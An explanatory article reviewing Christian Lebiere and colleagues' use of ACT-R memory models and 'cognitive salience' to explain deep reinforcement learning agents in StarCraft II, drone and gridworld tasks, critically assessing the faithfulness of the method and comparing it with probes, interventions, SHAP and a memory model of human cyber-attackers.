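# Christian Lebiere on using cognitive models to explain deep reinforcement learning agents

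## What were Lebiere and his colleagues trying to explain, and why with a model of human memory?

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. It has produced programs that play Go and Atari games and control robots, but the finished network outputs actions without an explanation. From 2018 to 2022, Christian Lebiere and several colleagues tried to supply explanations using ACT-R, a computational theory of human cognition. They recorded how a trained agent behaved in a game, loaded the records into ACT-R's model of human memory, and used it to estimate which features of a situation had influenced the agent's choice.

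Lebiere is on the research faculty in psychology at Carnegie Mellon University and helped to develop ACT-R. As a graduate student, Lebiere also co-developed Cascade-Correlation, an algorithm for training neural networks, according to a speaker's biography, UQAM's *Christian Lebiere* (2024). Sterling Somers and Konstantinos Mitsopoulos, who were first authors on the main papers, also worked at Carnegie Mellon. Robert Thomson was at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Peter Pirolli and Joel Schooler, co-authors on the 2022 article, were at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition.

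### Why a trained agent is hard to read

In reinforcement learning, as Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, an agent receives a description of the current state, picks an action, arrives in a new state and collects a reward. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. Training changes the policy so as to increase the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

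G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. In deep RL a neural network computes the policy and learns through many small adjustments to its numerical weights.

This procedure doesn't require the network to form concepts that a person would recognise. *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2018), the team's first paper on the subject, describes an agent that played a simple mission in the strategy game StarCraft II. The network took in the game state as a stack of image-like grids and converted it, over several layers, into 256 numbers, which it used to compute what type of action to take. A human player might think "the green beacon is in the way", but the numbers have no labels, and it is far from obvious how to find out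 whether anything in them corresponds to that thought.

A year later, *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) gave a general reason for the trouble. RL agents learn largely without human supervision, so there is little reason to expect their abstractions to resemble ours. Older AI systems worked by explicit logical steps and could print those steps. But Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that this often failed to satisfy users, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not in itself an explanation they can use.

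### Saliency maps and their limits

The usual tool in 2018 was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input image that most affect the network's output. One way to draw it uses gradients. If f(x) is the network's output for an image x, the map shows the derivative ∂f/∂x_i for every pixel i, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. This takes little computation and has a clear mathematical meaning. But Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the maps hard to interpret. The pixel changes that most affect the output often correspond to nothing that could happen in the game.

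They blurred the image instead. Their method smears a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again, and scores the patch by how far the network's output has moved:

S = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

I stands for the original frames, I′ for the same frames with the patch blurred in the latest one, and π_u for the network's raw scores for the possible actions, before it converts them into probabilities. Repeating this for patches across the whole frame gives a map.

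Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to an agent that beat the built-in opponent in the game Pong over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first supposed that it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But the map showed that while the agent lined up the shot, its output depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent and the ball behaved in a fully predictable way.

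Somers and colleagues were less satisfied with saliency maps. They wrote in 2019 that the maps often fail to show consistently what an agent is responding to, and that users struggle to get from the highlighted regions to a meaningful account of its behaviour. They offered no measurements for either complaint, and Greydanus and colleagues reported that their maps improved non-experts' ability to reason about the agents, which counts somewhat against the criticism. The Pong case does support part of it, though, because the map highlighted a paddle and the researchers supplied the idea of a rehearsed shot against a predictable opponent.

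Firmer support came from *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which compared what saliency maps suggest with what happens when someone changes the things in the game that a person would name. The maps did not reliably show which of these things cause the agent's behaviour, and the paper recommended using them only for exploration. That is still their main use in deep RL, according to the literature review in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

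Lebiere's team also used derivatives, but with respect to features such as "an orange beacon is present" or "the distance to the predator" instead of pixels. They took these features from what they called a human ontology, the set of concepts a person would use to describe the task. Their measure, cognitive salience, is the derivative of a model's answer with respect to such a feature. The network takes in pixels or grids, so they used ACT-R to build a second model that took in the named features and imitated the network.

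### ACT-R and decisions from memory

ACT-R is a psychological theory implemented as a computer program, with separate modules for vision, hearing, movement and memory. It stores facts in declarative memory and skills in procedural memory, as if-then rules. Each item in declarative memory is called a chunk, a set of named slots and their values. A simplified chunk for one moment of the StarCraft mission might be: green beacon, present; orange beacon, present; blocking, yes; action, select orange.

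Every chunk has an activation, a number that determines how easily the model recalls it. Activation is higher for chunks the model has encountered often or recently, and chunks linked to the current focus of attention get a further boost. When the model requests a memory, partial matching lets it recall chunks that only resemble the request, but subtracts a penalty from a chunk's activation for each slot that differs. The program then adds random noise, so the chunk that had the highest activation is the most likely to be recalled, but not certain to be.

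Ordinary retrieval returns one chunk. Blending, which the team's papers trace to Lebiere's 1999 work on mental arithmetic, returns an average of many chunks, each weighted by its probability of recall. Suppose a model of a game-playing agent is given a new position and its memory contains three similar ones, with recall probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent went left in the first and third positions and up in the second. The blended answer is 0.7 for left and 0.3 for up, so the model predicts that the agent will go left.

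Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Lebiere set out a theory of this way of deciding, called instance-based learning, in 2003. It holds that people become skilled at a task by accumulating memories of past situations and recalling those similar to the present one. According to *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026), a stored instance normally consists of a state, an action and an outcome. The model uses the remembered outcomes to favour actions that worked well before.

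Lebiere's team used the theory differently. From 2019 on, their game models stored the situations the agent met and the actions it took, but not how well those actions worked, because the aim was to copy the agent rather than to play well. Filling a memory with recorded behaviour like this is called model tracing. If the agent makes a systematic mistake, a good model of it should make the same one. The first memories in the 2018 StarCraft model instead paired situations from the agent's play with the action a human expert would have chosen, because the team wanted to find out where the expert's concepts failed to fit the agent.

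The method leaves out most of ACT-R. *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a workshop paper by Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), says that they used only the declarative memory module. The 2018 model also had if-then rules, but these did little more than carry out the action retrieved from memory. The team's software page, XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, describes the method as a form of k-nearest neighbours with extra terms for cognitive effects. K-nearest neighbours is a standard statistical technique that predicts a new case from the most similar old ones. What the team calls a cognitive model is thus a model of recall, without the vision, planning or goals that a full ACT-R model of a human player could have.

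### The case for a cognitive model

The team gave three reasons for choosing ACT-R. First, its symbols are readable, with chunks containing words like "blocking" and "select orange". Second, it also has a layer of continuous quantities beneath the symbols, the activations and similarities, which can connect to a neural network. In the 2018 model, each chunk also stored the 256 numbers from the network at that moment, and the model recalled whichever chunk had the most similar numbers. Third, Lebiere and other researchers had already joined ACT-R to a neural network called Leabra to classify images.

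Their last reason for using a model of human memory was that Somers and colleagues expected a system with human cognitive limits to produce explanations within those limits. A deep RL agent can respond to any number of features at once, and a person cannot follow them all. An explanation that lists every feature leaves the user with the original problem of working out what mattered.

ACT-R's numerical layer is a better reason than its readability to choose it over other methods. Decision trees are also readable, and they make up half of the 34 surrogate-model papers in Saulières's survey, a category that includes simple policies that imitate opaque ones. But a decision tree's answer jumps from one value to another at fixed thresholds, whereas a blended answer changes smoothly with the features, so its derivative is informative.

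The argument from human limits is the weakest of the three. The limits belong to the whole architecture, but the models use only one module of it. A blended answer can draw on every chunk in memory, which is more than a person could consciously consider. If the explanations are short, it is largely because the researchers gave the chunks few slots. In 2019 the team wrote only that it hoped the architecture's constraints would limit the output.

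The 2018 paper also set out when anyone would need such an explanation. The need is greatest, Somers and colleagues argued, when the agent's knowledge and the observer's do not match, and they described three such mismatches:

- The agent finds an optimal solution, but an unusual one.
- The agent misses a solution that a human expert knows.
- The task has so many features and possible actions that the expert cannot efficiently work out why the agent acted as it did.

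For an unusual solution or an overly complex task, they proposed to identify the features that most influenced the agent. A missed solution needs a different kind of explanation, because the agent may lack a concept that the expert has. For example, the StarCraft agent headed straight for the valuable orange beacon even when the green one stood in its path, and an observer would want to know whether it could not go around the obstacle or did not register it at all. A saliency map over pixels cannot directly show that a concept is missing, but a model with a slot named "blocking" at least lets the observer ask whether the agent lacks that concept.

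### Common ground and the COGLE project

The work was part of a four-year programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in May 2017 with 11 teams of developers. One team, led by the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), built COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), a system to explain the behaviour of simulated drones. PARC's partners included Carnegie Mellon, West Point and the Florida institute (Printed Electronics Now, 2017). COGLE had a learning layer of neural networks, an explanation layer for the user, and a cognitive layer between them, written in ACT-R, which was meant to connect the networks' abstractions to symbols that people use. DARPA funded the 2018 paper through a subcontract from PARC, and the 2020 paper also acknowledges an award from US Air Force research bodies.

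The meaning of "common ground" changed between 2017 and 2018. In PARC's 2017 announcement it meant a match between the concepts people use and the capabilities a machine has learned. In the 2018 paper it meant that the RL agent and the cognitive model played the same game at the same time, one receiving numbers and the other symbols. In 2019 the team published cognitive salience in the conference paper on StarCraft and drones, and in a shorter piece, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitively-Inspired Salience Computation for Intelligent Agents*. They noted that the method needed only a record of behaviour, so it could apply to people as well as machines. They did both in the 2020 workshop paper, building two memory models for one small grid game, one from a network's play and one from a human expert's.

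*Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2021), the last article in the series, uses the term in this sense. It appeared online in September 2021 and in a 2022 issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science*. This account of it is based on its abstract, and the experimental details come from the conference papers of 2018 to 2020. The article argues that cognitive models can serve as common ground between human users and deep RL algorithms. If researchers describe both the person and the network with the same kind of model, they can compare how the two decide, find where they differ, and explain the network's behaviour in terms the person understands. In 2020, Mitsopoulos and colleagues had suggested that a system with a model of each could detect when the AI was about to do something the user would not expect, and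 offer an explanation at that point.

This is the strongest reason for using a model of human memory, because a decision tree is not meant to describe how people decide. The models of the person and the network work in the same way, so any difference between them must come from the recorded behaviour or from the settings that the researchers fitted to it. This allows a clean comparison of what the person and the network do. It also allows a comparison of how they decide, but only if recall from memory is a fair description of the network, and using the same kind of model for both does not show that it is.

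## What did the models show about the StarCraft, gridworld and drone agents?

Lebiere's team published four experiments between 2018 and 2020. Two were on an agent playing StarCraft II, one on a simulated drone, and one on an agent in a small grid game. In the 2018 experiment, the team examined whether the StarCraft agent lacked a concept that a human player would have. In the later ones, they used cognitive salience to examine what had influenced an agent's choices.

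### The agent that walked into the green beacon

In the StarCraft task, a soldier has to reach a beacon, and an orange beacon is worth more than a green one. Some scenes contain one beacon and others contain both, sometimes with the green beacon directly between the soldier and the orange one. The soldier collects the reward for the first beacon it touches, and then a new scene begins. The best strategy is to click on the orange beacon whenever there is one, but to steer the soldier to one side first if the green beacon is in the way.

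The trained agent clicked on the orange beacon whenever there was one, so in the blocking scenes the soldier walked into the green beacon and collected the smaller reward. Somers and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent was unable to go around an obstacle or lacked the concept of "blocking".

To find out, they examined the layer of 256 numbers in the agent's network. They recorded 50 two-minute games and stored up to 10 moments for each of four kinds of scene: only the green beacon, only the orange beacon, both with a clear path, and both with the green beacon blocking the path. They picked moments whose sets of numbers differed widely from one another, so that a small memory would cover much of the network's range. With each moment they stored the expert's action, which was "select around" for blocking scenes.

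As the agent played, the model then predicted its action in each new scene by recalling the action from the chunk whose numbers were closest to the scene's. It also stored a new chunk containing a description of the scene, the scene's numbers and the recalled action.

High accuracy was not the goal, because the model's errors could show whether the network's activity distinguished blocking scenes from clear ones. If the activity in blocking scenes had been distinctive, the closest chunk to each would nearly always have been another blocking scene, and the model would have predicted "select around". Since the agent never went around, the model would have been wrong about nearly every blocking scene and right about nearly every clear one. If the activity had been the same in both kinds of scene, the model would have mixed the two answers in the same proportion for both.

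Somers and colleagues ran the model 100 times, on 10 games of about 25 scenes each. It predicted the agent's action correctly 70.09% of the time overall. For each kind of scene, the table gives the percentage of scenes in which the model predicted each action.

| Scene | Select green | Select orange | Select around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green only | 99.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Orange only | 3.63 | 88.39 | 7.98 |
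| Both, path clear | 0.18 | 49.04 | 50.80 |
| Both, green blocking | 0.17 | 36.04 | 63.88 |

The model was nearly always right with one beacon on the screen, but with two it was right in 49.04% of the clear scenes and 36.04% of the blocking ones. Almost all its errors were predictions of "select around". As a result, it paired blocking scenes with "select orange" and clear scenes with "select around", each about 10 times per run, though the expert's memory contained neither combination. The team had expected the model to produce only the first combination. They took the presence of both as a sign that the network did not distinguish the two kinds of scene, and concluded that the agent lacked the concept "blocking".

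To confirm this, the team plotted the 256-number vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep nearby points together. The plot had three clusters, one for scenes with only the green beacon, one for scenes with only the orange beacon, and one for scenes with both. The blocking and clear scenes overlapped completely.

### Could the network have registered the obstacle after all?

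Somers and colleagues do not discuss the objections that follow, but their own figures and the design of the network raise them.

The model predicted "select around" in 63.88% of scenes where the green beacon was in the way and 50.80% of scenes where it wasn't. Over roughly 25,000 scenes, about half of them with two beacons, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be chance, so the layer held some information that distinguished the two kinds of scene. That information may not have been about blocking itself, because blocking scenes also differ in simpler ways, such as how the beacons are spaced.

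The t-SNE plot adds little, since it used the same 256 numbers as the model. Overlap in such a plot is also weak evidence that two groups are alike. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that t-SNE can plot data with two clear clusters as a shapeless blob. In one example, adding a single point to the data destroyed the clusters in the plot.

The choice of layer is a larger problem. The agent's network, copied from a design by Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) in *StarCraft II*, splits in two after its early layers. One branch runs through the 256-number layer and chooses the type of action, such as a click. The other bypasses that layer and chooses where to click. Somers and colleagues knew this, and chose the 256-number layer because they wanted one that represented whole scenes rather than positions. But walking to the orange beacon and walking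 around the green one both take clicks, and differ only in where the clicks land, so the layer could do its part in choosing actions without representing blocking.

However, the same layer also feeds the network's estimate of future reward. Blocking scenes ended in a smaller reward for this agent, so training should have pushed the layer to separate them at least a little, and this may have produced the 13-point gap.

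The branch that chooses the location is also unlikely to represent the concept. In the design by Vinyals and colleagues, the score for clicking on any point depends on a patch of the input grids only 7 cells across, because the early layers apply a 5×5 filter and then a 3×3 one. On a 32×32 grid, the size that Somers and colleagues give as an example, a soldier and two beacons will seldom fit inside one patch. Such limits can greatly affect performance. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find the right sequence of keys and locked boxes in a small room. Agents with a component that compared distant objects solved over 98% of the levels, and agents without it solved less than 75%.

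The StarCraft agent's failure may therefore have come from its network's design. Even if the 256-number layer encoded the obstacle, that layer had no connection to the part that chose where to click. Watching the agent play is enough to show that it did not act on "blocking". The memory model was meant to determine whether the agent failed to detect the obstacle or could not go around it, but the results do not show which.

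Researchers now test such claims more directly. For example, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in every recurrent layer of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They compared the results with what they could read from the raw input, then altered the network's activity to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

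### The negative salience of "blocking"

In 2019 the team returned to the same task with cognitive salience. This time, according to Somers and colleagues, the memory held the agent's own choices. They reduced it to 20 examples, with at least one of each kind of scene, and again selected vectors that were far apart. They also built a prototype display that showed the salience of "green", "orange" and "blocking", with one chart for the blended prediction and one for each action.

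They described the display for one blocking scene, in which the model correctly predicted "select orange". The orange beacon's presence had by far the largest influence on that prediction, while the green beacon had a small negative salience and "blocking" had a larger negative one. They wrote that these saliences, together with the absence of any move to go around, showed that the agent had not formed the concept "blocking".

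The salience suggests the opposite. If an agent does not register a feature, that feature should not influence its choices, and its salience should be near zero. Somers and colleagues applied this rule elsewhere in the same paper, to a faulty program they wrote for loading a drone with supplies, which never loaded water whatever the hiker needed. The model's estimate for water had zero salience for every feature, and they took this as a strong sign that no feature affected whether the program loaded water. By the same rule, a clearly negative salience for "blocking" means that the obstacle made the agent less likely to choose the orange beacon, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that always chose it.

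The negative sign is also puzzling given how the method works. The agent went for the orange beacon in every blocking scene, but sometimes went for the green one in other scenes, because some had only a green beacon. Making the current scene more like a blocking scene should therefore have led the model to give more weight to chunks in which the agent chose orange, so the salience of "blocking" for "select orange" should have been positive or zero. A memory that paired blocking scenes with "select around", as the expert's did in 2018, would produce a negative value. But the 2019 memory, as the team describes it, had no such pairings, and the paper offers no other explanation.

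### Averaging the drone's actions

The 2019 paper also applied salience to an agent that flew a fixed-wing drone in a simplified three-dimensional grid world. The agent had to reach a lost hiker and drop a package nearby. Its network received a 20-by-20 map and a 5-by-5 view showing a vertical slice of the terrain around the drone. The drone could move in five directions, from hard left to hard right, while climbing, descending or staying level, for a total of 15 movements. A sixteenth action dropped the package.

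The agent usually succeeded, but it sometimes took a bizarre route or circled the hiker many times before the drop. Somers and colleagues thought this made the agent a good case for explanation. Their display placed a bar above each of the five columns in the drone's view to show how much that column had influenced the decision.

In the published example, trees filled four of the five columns at the drone's altitude, and the fifth was safe. The trees had high salience and the safe column had low salience. The team had not expected this, but suggested that the drone was avoiding danger rather than seeking safety. That is possible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and they could have explained the opposite result equally well. They also did not apply the display to the circling.

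A more basic difficulty is how the prediction was calculated. In StarCraft, each possible action had its own slot, so blending gave each action a separate score. For the drone's 15 movements, the team instead gave each movement a number and blended the numbers. In the example, the result was 6.8, which they rounded to 7, the action for flying forward and left along a gap in the trees.

An average like this makes sense for quantities such as speed or distance, but action numbers are only labels. If every similar memory contained action 7 or a close variant of it, 6.8 would be a fair summary. But a model would also output 6.8 if it gave memories of action 2 a weight of 0.52 and memories of action 12 a weight of 0.48, and it would then predict an action the agent had taken in none of them. Similarly, if the drone had passed a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the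 average could steer it into the tree.

The salience has the same defect because it is the derivative of that average. A tall bar over a column means that the column changes the average action number a lot, which is different from making one movement more likely than another. Renumbering the actions could change the bars even if the drone's behaviour stayed the same. The paper gives no figure for how often the model predicted the drone's actions correctly, so readers cannot tell whether the averaging caused errors in practice.

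### Baiting the predator

In the 2020 gridworld experiment, each action again had its own slot, so the blended answer was the probability of each move. Mitsopoulos and colleagues name two examples in the abstract of their 2022 article, a gridworld and StarCraft II.

In the 2020 workshop paper, Mitsopoulos and colleagues describe the game as played on a 10-by-10 grid. The player has to reach a goal guarded by a predator, and can move in four directions or wait. The predator places itself on the shortest path between the player and the goal. It chases the player if the player comes within two steps, and goes back once it is more than three steps from the goal.

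The player can win either by dodging until the predator moves out of the way by mistake, or by baiting it, which means stopping two steps away and waiting for it to attack. The predator always heads for the square where the player last was, so it cannot catch a player who keeps moving and doesn't run into a wall. The player can then slip past to the goal.

The team recorded 500 games by the trained network and 500 by an expert human, and loaded each set into a separate memory model. Each chunk stored the angle and distance to the goal and to the predator, the distances to the four walls, and the move. The team adjusted each model's settings on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The model of the network predicted about 85% of its moves, and the model of the human about 75%. Guessing at random among the five moves would be right 20% of the time. The team did not report how well a simpler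 imitator would have done, so it isn't clear how much the ACT-R memory contributed.

Mitsopoulos and colleagues gave these percentages little weight, since moving left and then down leads to the same square as moving down and then left. They thought it more informative to have each model play 500 rounds of the game. The network had reached the goal in 100% of its games and the human in 98%, while both models reached it in 94%. A model that only copies past moves could easily drift into positions its memory doesn't cover, so this is good evidence that the chunks contained most of what a player needs to play this game.

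Both players used the bait, but the human tended to walk straight at the predator before waiting, while the network tended to stop diagonal to it. In the last seven steps before the goal, each model's distances closely matched those of the player it had copied.

This is the clearest example of what the team meant by common ground, but it compares one network with very few people. Members of the team played the human games, and they already knew the predator's rules. Someone new to the game might have played differently, and so might a second network trained from a different random start. The team called the difference slight but did not report how much either player varied from game to game.

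The salience results fit the gridworld game better than the other results fit StarCraft or the drone task. One step before the network waited, the angle to the goal had the most influence on the model's prediction, as one would expect of a player choosing a direction. On the step when it waited, the distance to the predator had far more influence. The predator attacks at a distance of two steps, so a player using the bait has to watch that distance. Here the team could check the explanation against a rule they had written into the game, and the explanation was consistent with it.

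They showed this shift only for the model of the network and wrote that they expected similar results for the human. But the network and the human approached the predator differently, so their saliences might well have differed too, for instance in the influence of the angle to the predator. Comparing them would have tested whether salience can reveal a difference in how two players decide, which was the reason for building a model of each.

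## Do the explanations reflect how the agent decides, and do they help people?

The gridworld salience agreed with the rules of the game, but the team calculated it from the memory model, not from the network that made the moves. A high salience for "distance to the predator" therefore describes the network only if the model and the network use that feature in similar ways. This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the agent's decision.

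### Why matching the agent's moves is not enough

Somers and colleagues wanted salience to help users work out which features the agent considers most important. Their shorter 2019 piece described using a cognitive model to "mirror the actions" of the agent, but two systems can choose the same actions for different reasons.

Suppose a network responds only to feature A, and feature B has the same value as A in every recorded game. A memory model with a slot for each feature can reproduce the agent's decisions in those games perfectly. If the model applies the same penalty for a mismatch in either slot, it will give A and B equal salience, even though the network ignores B. Recording more games of this kind won't reveal the error, because A and B will have the same value in those games too.

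Features in real games also overlap, though less than this. The gridworld's predator guards the goal, so the angle to the predator is often close to the angle to the goal. A network that used only one angle could look much like one that used only the other.

The test with the faulty drone-loading program avoided this problem. Somers and colleagues supplied data for all 16 combinations of four needs (food, water, first aid and communications), so the needs were uncorrelated. The salience correctly showed that the other three needs had almost no influence on whether the program loaded first aid. This is a fair check of the method, but an easier one than a game, where the agent's choices determine which situations arise and many combinations of features never occur.

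Nobody has measured how often a memory model and a deep RL agent agree on actions but differ on features. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured something similar for language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, to find out when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. They measured each pair's agreement by r², which runs from 0 to 1. The median was 0.718 for how strongly the models favoured "yes" over "no", but only 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. The gap narrowed when they compared only questions with the same correct answer, and reversed when both models answered correctly.

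These figures don't carry over directly, because nobody had fitted the language models to imitate one another. But all eleven were neural networks of broadly the same kind, and they resemble each other much more than a store of recorded games resembles a deep RL network.

The team could test faithfulness in the gridworld by moving the predator one square, rerunning the network and checking whether its choice changed as the salience predicted. In 2019, Somers and colleagues reported no such test for the StarCraft agent or the drone.

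### The features people chose

Salience can also be measured only for the features that researchers put into the chunks. In StarCraft these were "green", "orange" and "blocking", and Somers and colleagues noted that they described the true state of the game and did not come from the agent. If an agent relies on something that has no slot, the model will attribute that influence to whichever named feature correlates with it. The Pong agent relied mostly on its own paddle, but a memory model with slots only for the ball might have predicted the shot well and shown the ball as the main influence.

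Somers and colleagues chose human features so that users could understand the explanations. They also saw it as an advantage that the method works with any agent, regardless of its internal workings. They acknowledged that the salience calculation for the loading program did not use any information about the program's internals.

Human concepts are a good form for an explanation, but a readable explanation can still be wrong. A method that never examines the network can apply to any agent, but it cannot show what the network uses. The StarCraft version was tied more closely to the network because it used the network's 256 numbers to find similar memories. This required access to the network's internals, so the method no longer suited every agent.

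These objections do not rule out a more modest version of the team's claim. Somers and colleagues wrote that in StarCraft they were assessing when, and if, the agent was "behaving in a manner consistent with these representations". A model that predicts behaviour well can support that claim, because it is about behaviour.

The team's XAITK toolkit page lists the method's limitations as the usual ones of k-nearest neighbours, and the only application it mentions is a gridworld. K-nearest neighbours predicts poorly for situations unlike any in its memory. It also works less well as the number of features grows, because the stored cases then tend to be about equally far away. Irrelevant features affect which cases count as similar unless someone reduces their weight. This matters for faithfulness because a slot that the network does not use can still affect what the model recalls and so gain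 salience.

Researchers still choose features by hand. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explained agents in a small strategy game using features that experts had picked, the number of units of each type. They argued that even automatic methods for finding concepts need people to group and prune the results. Their method estimates how changing one number affects another while adjusting for the rest, so it handles overlapping features better than a memory model with equal penalties. It works only if the features include everything relevant, which they state as an assumption.

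### Studying the network itself

Other recent work combines records of behaviour with evidence from inside the network. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used methods from research on animals to study agents that had to survive on a 96-by-96 grid with food, water and predators. The agents could see only a 9-by-11 window of the grid. The researchers used regression to find out what affected which food patch an agent chose to revisit. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, their source of food, and avoided patches where they had met more predators.

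This regression shares a weakness with cognitive salience, since both relate choices to features that researchers selected. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to read the agent's position from its network's activity. The decoder recovered positions, relative to the starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. It did no better than chance unless the researchers had also trained the network to predict the agent's position.

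Even a successful decoder, or probe, shows only that a network contains the information. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) separates this claim from the claim that the network's behaviour depends on the information. It treats decoders mainly as evidence for the first claim and interventions, which change the network's internal activity and track the result, mainly as evidence for the second.

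Bush and colleagues used both methods on their Sokoban agent, which pushes boxes onto targets in an 8-by-8 grid. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Each possible answer k has its own vector of weights, w_k. To make the network represent that answer for a square, they added the vector to the network's activity g for that square:

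g′ = g + w_k

They tried this on 200 levels in which the agent normally took a short route but could take a longer one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never take and the first step of the long route as one it would take. The agent then took the long route and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% to 33.7% of attempts. Making the agent push a box along a longer route was harder, with success rates of 56.2% to 80.6%.

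Cognitive salience has no comparable evidence. Bush and colleagues also chose their concepts in advance, but their interventions should have failed if the agent had not used those concepts. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) extends the analysis of Sokoban agents to the planning mechanism itself, on the grounds that much earlier work stopped at features and concepts.

Researchers can also look for concepts without naming them first. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small agent had to work out from feedback which shapes belonged in which buckets. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the agent's activity as a set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Some units matched concepts in the task, and others matched particular moves in the agent's strategy. People still had to interpret the units,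 but they could discover concepts they had not thought to list.

All these methods require access to the network, whereas cognitive salience can work from a log of situations and actions. This matters if the agent's owner does not let anyone inspect the agent. Many other explanation methods also rely on a stand-in. *ReShap* (2026), for instance, replaces agents with decision trees and simple regressions, and measures fidelity by how often the stand-in chooses the agent's action. The objection to cognitive salience applies to these stand-ins too, and a high fidelity score does not answer it.

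### The comparison with SHAP

The team later applied cognitive salience to cybersecurity. In *A Novel Approach to Intrusion Detection Using a Cognitively-Inspired Algorithm*, Thomson, Cranford and colleagues (2024) built a memory model that sorted network traffic into normal connections and nine kinds of attack. With 18 stored examples, it distinguished attacks from normal traffic with 71% accuracy, which rose to 83% with 50 examples of each attack. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached nearly 96% after training on the full dataset of over 175,000 examples.

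In this study the memory model made the decisions itself, so its salience described the system that was deciding, and the faithfulness objection doesn't apply to that use. But the results show that models with similar errors can rank features differently. Thomson and colleagues calculated salience for a random sample of 5,000 connections and compared the overall ranking with the random forest's. The two models tended to confuse the same types of traffic, but "sbytes", the number of bytes sent by the source, ranked second in the random forest and was not among the 20 most salient features in the memory model. Thomson and colleagues wrote that the difference needed more research.

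Part of the difference may come from units. One extra byte hardly changes a transfer of several thousand, so the byte count could have a small derivative, and thus low salience, but still matter a great deal over its full range.

A year later, Thomson, Cranford and Lebiere (2025), in *Investigating Cognitive Salience and SHAPley Values for Model Explainability in Intrusion Detection*, compared salience with SHAP on three datasets: UNSW-NB15, which the 2024 study had used, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. SHAP is a widely used measure of feature influence that comes from game theory. It treats the features as players who share the credit for a prediction. The credit for feature i is

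φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features without i, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in S. The formula averages how much the prediction changes when feature i is added, over every order in which the features could be added. If a classifier raises an alarm only when two features are both suspicious, each feature gets half the credit for the alarm.

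SHAP and salience can differ even when both are calculated correctly. If all the memories similar to a connection have the label "attack", a small change in any feature doesn't change the answer, so every salience is close to zero. SHAP can still assign large values to the features that distinguish this connection from ordinary traffic.

Thomson and colleagues reported that salience runs in near real time and scales better than the versions of SHAP for decision trees. They also discussed cases in which the results vary. Speed is useful for monitoring live traffic, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful. Their proposal to use model tracing to explain the decisions of other classifiers is open to the original objection.

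They presented it as a strength that salience reflects how recent and frequent memories are, and the order in which they arrived, even when the system being explained is a machine-learning model. How often an example appears in training can affect a classifier. But once training has fixed the classifier's weights, the order in which researchers load records into a separate memory model does not affect what the classifier does.

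### A memory model of human attackers

For people, such memory effects are a reasonable assumption, and the team has better evidence that its models describe human behaviour. Cranford, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making*, applied salience to a model of people playing the Insider Attack Game. In each of 100 trials, a player picks one of six computers to hack, knowing the reward, the penalty and the probability that one of two defenders is watching it. The player then sometimes sees a warning that a defender is watching. Some warnings are bluffs, but a message that nobody is watching is always true. The player can attack or withdraw for zero points.

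The defence algorithm sets the rate of bluffing so that a perfectly rational player would withdraw after every warning, and so attack on only a third of trials. People attacked on about 80% of trials. The memory model reproduced this high rate, and its average attack rate on each trial correlated with theirs (r = 0.73), with a root-mean-square error of four percentage points. It also matched the variation between players. About 40% of people attacked on at least 95% of trials, as did about 40% of model runs.

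This model stored outcomes and included the effects of recency and frequency, unlike the models of RL agents. According to Cranford and colleagues, the team had left those effects out for RL agents because there was no reason to expect an agent's memory to decay.

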